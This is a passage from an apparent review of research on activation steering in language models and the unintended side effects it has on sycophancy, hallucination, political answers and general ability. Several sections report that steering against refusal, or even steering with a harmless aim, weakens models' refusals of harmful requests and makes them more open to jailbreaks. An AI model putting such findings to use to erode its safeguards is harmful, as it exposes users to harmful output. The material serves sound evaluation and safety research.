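| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or reduce sycophancy. It could make the models refuse less but not more, and it slightly increased hallucination in both directions. All these settings came from the same 3-point budget, so some probably lowered mathematics scores without producing the intended behaviour. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings.

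Raj also steered one behaviour while measuring another, in 1,176 combinations of model, layer and behaviours. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would rise or fall (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted by how much (0.04). Checking that two vectors point in different directions therefore can't replace testing both behaviours.

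### Persona vectors and steering during training

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced them in 2025, along with two ways to suppress a trait. The first subtracts the vector while the model generates text. The second, called preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights. The finished model runs without steering, but its weights have changed, as with KL-then-steer.

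Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two on a task where the trait and the ability are hard to separate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that postdate its original training data, each presented in 20 different conversations. A true fact that is missing from a model's training data looks much like an invented one to the model, so training it to state new facts can also teach it to make things up.

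Before training on the new facts, the model answered about 6 per cent of questions on them correctly, and afterwards 93 per cent. Each method was then set to the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector during generation cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent, while adding it during training (preventative steering) left accuracy at 79 per cent. Subtraction also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering left them intact.

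The comparison is fair because both methods suppressed hallucination equally, though it covers only one model and one kind of task. Even preventative steering lowered scores by 14 points on the facts that the training was meant to teach, a loss that MMLU alone would not have shown.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the MMLU check on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using training data that encourages sycophancy or hallucination. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 3, MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points, even though refusal behaviour sometimes changed a great deal. But the steering only partly suppressed the traits, and hallucination scores were still between 70 and 95 per cent at the highest strength. The suppression and the change in MMLU may both have been small because Tang, Murillo and colleagues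 steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Few studies have measured how much general ability larger models lose when steered. None of those below repeats Raj's procedure of setting a budget, freezing the steering and retesting on new questions. Their results range from no measurable loss to a large one.

Herbster and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU with the strengths that had worked best for honesty and compassion:

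| Steering | MMLU, honesty | MMLU, compassion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 78.9 | 82.1 |

At higher strengths, uniform steering reduced even the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy to below 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The mirror rule, which barely moves tokens near the boundary, lowered accuracy by about 3 points or less.

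*Capping* gave a more favourable result. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. Capping keeps hidden states from falling below a set level along this direction. On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the layers and the level using the same tests, so some of that success could be due to chance and disappear in a retest.

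Two other studies found that ordinary vectors changed benchmark scores only slightly. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), scores on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5 per cent on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B towards six personality traits. GSM8K accuracy was 97.0 per cent without steering and between 95.5 and 97.5 with it, and MMLU hardly changed. Prompting for the same traits sometimes lowered scores more. A prompt for a curt tone lowered GSM8K to 91.0 per cent, and one for an anxious tone lowered MMLU from 76.8 to 70.6. These results provide little evidence about strong steering, and in the same team's personality tests on a smaller Llama model, the vectors changed the traits much less than prompts did.

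For models that reason at length before answering, the difficulty of the problems seems to matter. Vitenko's method for shortening reasoning cut Qwen3-1.7B's output on GSM8K by 46 per cent and its accuracy by only 0.8 points. On the harder MATH-500 it saved 31 per cent and cost 3.1 points, more than the 2 points that Vitenko had decided beforehand to tolerate. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size, up to 235 billion parameters. (On these problems, the smallest model also switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its steered answers.)

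Part of this loss comes from the aim itself, because some of the checks that steering removes would have caught mistakes on hard problems. Vitenko could predict fairly well from the hidden states when a useful check was about to start, but two attempts to keep those checks did not improve the trade-off between length and accuracy.

Steering reasoning models without changing their hidden states may be safer. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) have the model write several candidates for each sentence, then keep the one that a small classifier rates most likely to lead to the wanted behaviour. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-14B, this gave better output than adding a mean-difference vector, but the model had to generate many sentences that were then discarded.

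## Which other behaviours change as well?

Steering can change behaviours that fluency ratings and exam scores don't cover. A model steered to be brief may still write fluently and score well on MMLU, but stop giving examples or saying when it is unsure.

Some side effects come from brevity itself, since a short answer has less room for examples. Others can come from the steering vector. If the brief answers used to build it are also less friendly than the long ones, subtracting one set from the other leaves both differences in the vector.

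Another possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, if three features are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, moving the hidden state by 1 along one arrow also moves it by −0.5 along each of the other two. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) offer superposition only as a hypothesis to explain the side effects they measured.

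### How 67 behaviours affect one another

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours include taking initiative, using analogies, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. They worked as follows:

1. They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and checked whether it reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52 working vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.
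2. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stayed fluent. Perplexity could rise by at most 20 per cent, and they also ruled out repetitive text.
3. They steered the model on 96 prompts, including vague requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems and messages from angry customers. With five strengths and four samples at each, every vector produced 1,920 answers.
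4. A judge model scored each answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores and calculated how much the measured behaviour changed across the range of strengths.

The result is a matrix with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the side effects they tested were statistically significant, depending on the model. On average, steering one behaviour changed about 22 others on Gemma-3-4B and 32 or 33 on the other two models. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Some of the largest on Gemma-3-4B were:

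| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Keeping things simple for novices | +0.89 |

These figures measure the change from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive steering, so going from no steering to either extreme would cause about half the change. In a small check, random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

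Some side effects are easy to explain, such as minimal answers containing fewer examples, but it is less obvious why a vector for explaining policies clearly should make a model take more initiative. Part of the reason is probably that many vectors also make answers more or less elaborate, a pattern that accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. Vectors that encourage fuller answers tend to increase initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help together. Length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the side effects, and about half of the significant side effects barely changed when Ong's team removed the shared pattern.

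Some vectors affect far more behaviours than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering with the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering with the one for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

All these scores depend on the judge model. A second judge from another developer put the answers it rescored in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Agreement with people was less certain, because the judge model met the team's standard for agreement with one researcher's ratings on only four of 15 behaviours.

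### Why vector similarity is a poor guide

Even if steering towards behaviour A increases behaviour B, steering towards B may not increase A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

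Comparing steering vectors can give wrong predictions about side effects. Developers sometimes check for side effects this way because they assume that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for how steering behaviour A changes behaviour B as for how steering B changes A. If one of these effects is an increase and the other is a decrease, at least one prediction is wrong.

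In tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, plain cosine similarity explained between 1 and 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, depending on the model. The best of several refined versions explained 23 per cent, but Ong's team chose it after seeing the results. Raj also found only a weak link between vector similarity and effects on other behaviours. Similarity to a refusal vector predicted changes in refusal equally poorly, so a vector at right angles to it may still change refusal.

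### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model at all. Their forecast of how steering behaviour i changes behaviour j is

forecast = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i. The matrix W estimates what v_i becomes four or five layers later. The probe r_j is a simple linear model that estimates the judge's score for behaviour j from the hidden state at that layer. The team fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

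The forecast can differ in the two directions because it uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one. Suppose hidden states have two numbers and W leaves vectors unchanged:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness changes the disclosure of uncertainty by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5. Steering towards disclosure changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, and from that alone we would expect neither steering vector to affect the other behaviour.

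To test the forecasts, Ong's team ranked the predicted side effects and compared that order with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect. The ranges cover the three models:

| Method | What it needs | Predicting the effects of a new vector | Predicting changes in a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Forecast | Unsteered answers | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
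| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour | A measured matrix | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

The forecast did better than cosine similarity but remained far from the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Much of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because replacing W's estimate with the actual change in the hidden states usually improved the forecast only slightly.

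The forecast was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease than for finding the largest changes. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, it got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. A behaviour's average change under other vectors was a better guide to the size of a change, because some behaviours shift easily whichever vector is used. However, calculating that average requires steering the model many times.

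### Social behaviour, morality and politics

Siu and colleagues studied the side effects of steering on safety. Their benchmark, first released in 2025, has 18 datasets in nine areas, including hallucination, bias, reasoning and social behaviour. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with one of five aims: fewer answers that conflict with a supplied text, fewer unsupported claims, less explicit bias, less implicit bias, or fewer refusals. They included the last aim to test how robust the models' safeguards were.

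The study compared Contrastive Activation Addition with four other methods. Like Contrastive Activation Addition, DIM and ACE start from a mean difference, but DIM removes the hidden state's component along it and ACE resets that component to a typical value. PCA and LAT add directions along which the hidden states, or the differences between them, vary most.

Siu's team call unwanted changes in other areas *entanglement*, and measure it as

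√(average of the squared changes in score)

If one dataset's score rises by 10 points and another's falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Entanglement measures the typical size of the changes, regardless of whether they were good or bad.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2 points for every aim. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. The largest individual changes were much bigger:

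- Scores for social behaviour fell by up to 76 per cent. This area covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.
- Steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 per cent, although the effect on Qwen was negligible.
- Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by anything from 25 per cent to the right to 28 per cent to the left. When the aim was to stop answers conflicting with the supplied text, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right.

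Two methods with the same aim can have different side effects. When Siu's team steered Llama away from unsupported claims, PCA also reduced conflicts with supplied texts, while Contrastive Activation Addition increased them. The team also found that steering with a harmless aim can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

These changes occurred even though the team rejected any combination of layer and strength that shifted the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of more than 0.1 nats on average after ordinary instructions. This limit did help, since dropping it often more than doubled entanglement when the aim was to reduce refusals or hallucinations. But it restricted only the average divergence at the first token of each answer. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between behaviours, so even a method designed to minimise off-target divergence can leave a small change where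 it does the most harm.

Replacing the KL limit with a detector like CAST's also limited entanglement for most steering goals. It worked poorly for bias because the test questions looked so much like ordinary requests that the detector switched steering on too often.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate the things that steering should leave alone into three groups. One of their experiments steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. For that aim, the three kinds of specificity are:

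- **General:** the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, such as solving school mathematics problems.
- **Control:** the model keeps closely related behaviour that it still needs. Here, it should still answer from memory when there is no text.
- **Robustness:** the related behaviour also survives in unfamiliar or misleading conditions. Here, the model should still answer from memory when the text is irrelevant.

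For example, one question is who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but the supplied text names the Duke Blue Devils. The steered model should answer Duke when it has that text, and Arkansas when it has no text or has one that mentions only the Kentucky Wildcats' win in 1996.

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the desired one, before and after steering with a mean-difference vector:

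| What comes with the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text that contradicts the model's memory | 35 → 52 | 55 → 80 | 52 → 62 | 55 → 69 |
| No text | 49 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 32 → 27 | 18 → 20 |
| A distracting text | 46 → 25 | 25 → 4 | 22 → 4 | 14 → 1 |

Steering had the intended effect. The models answered almost as well as before when given no text, but much worse when given a distracting one. The vector may simply have made them more likely to repeat whatever the text contained, which helps only when the text answers the question.

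Accuracy with distracting texts fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of method and model, while general ability and control mostly held up. Exceptions included a vector trained directly on the desired answers, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 27 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

To preserve control, Goyal and Daumé included training examples that paired the remembered answer with a question that had no text, and they chose the steering strength to balance the intended effect against control. They didn't select for robustness, so it is less surprising that steering preserved control but not robustness.

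Steering four models to stop refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous also made all four more vulnerable to jailbreaks, though their general abilities and refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly held up.

### What an average can hide

Steering can score well overall even when it changes the wrong outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered models away from social stereotypes. This suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained (base) models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. The difference was not visible in the overall scores.

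An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is the share of answers that go against a stereotype:

| Answers, % | Before steering | Pretrained model, steered | Fine-tuned model, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Against the stereotype | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Unrelated to it | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Steering raises the score from 40 to 60 for both models, but it halves the number of stereotyped answers only in the pretrained model. The fine-tuned model gives as many stereotyped answers as before, and its score improves only because it no longer gives unrelated answers.

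Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates hidden states along fewer directions, which would make it harder to change one behaviour without changing others. Whether or not they are right, a vector that works as intended on a pretrained model still needs testing on the fine-tuned version.

Averages across models can also hide large shifts in opposite directions. The two largest political shifts in *SteeringSafety* are 25 per cent to the right and 28 per cent to the left, but they average out at 1.5 per cent to the left.

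### What a developer could check before use

Side effects depend on the model, the method and the aim, so a developer should test the exact model, vector and strength that users will get. For a single vector, measuring them directly is practical. The procedure Ong's team used needs 1,920 steered answers per vector, about as many as the unsteered answers they used to fit the forecast. Forecasting saves work mainly when there are dozens of vectors to compare. It can suggest what to test first, but 22 to 32 per cent of its strongest predictions were in the wrong direction, so it can't replace direct measurement.

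The tests should cover sycophancy and answers to moral and political questions, which changed most in *SteeringSafety*. They should also cover refusals, even when the aim of the steering has nothing to do with safety. The abilities closest to that aim should be tested in both ordinary and misleading conditions. A model that answers from company documents, for example, should be tested with the right document, with no document, and with a document on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer.

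Some of the misleading cases should not be used to choose the vector or its strength. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning against known jailbreaks may not protect a model from new ones. If the tests show weaker refusals, the vector may be repairable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, presented at a 2026 workshop, attributes the loss of safety to a separable part of the vector and reports that removing this part restores safety with little loss of the intended effect.

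Developers should record how often each kind of answer occurs before and after steering, because a single score may not show which answers changed. They should also read a sample of the answers themselves, since a judge model may assess a behaviour differently than people do. Ong, Siu, Goyal and their co-authors only tested models with up to 12 billion parameters. Anyone steering a larger model can use their results to decide what to test, but not to predict how much will change.
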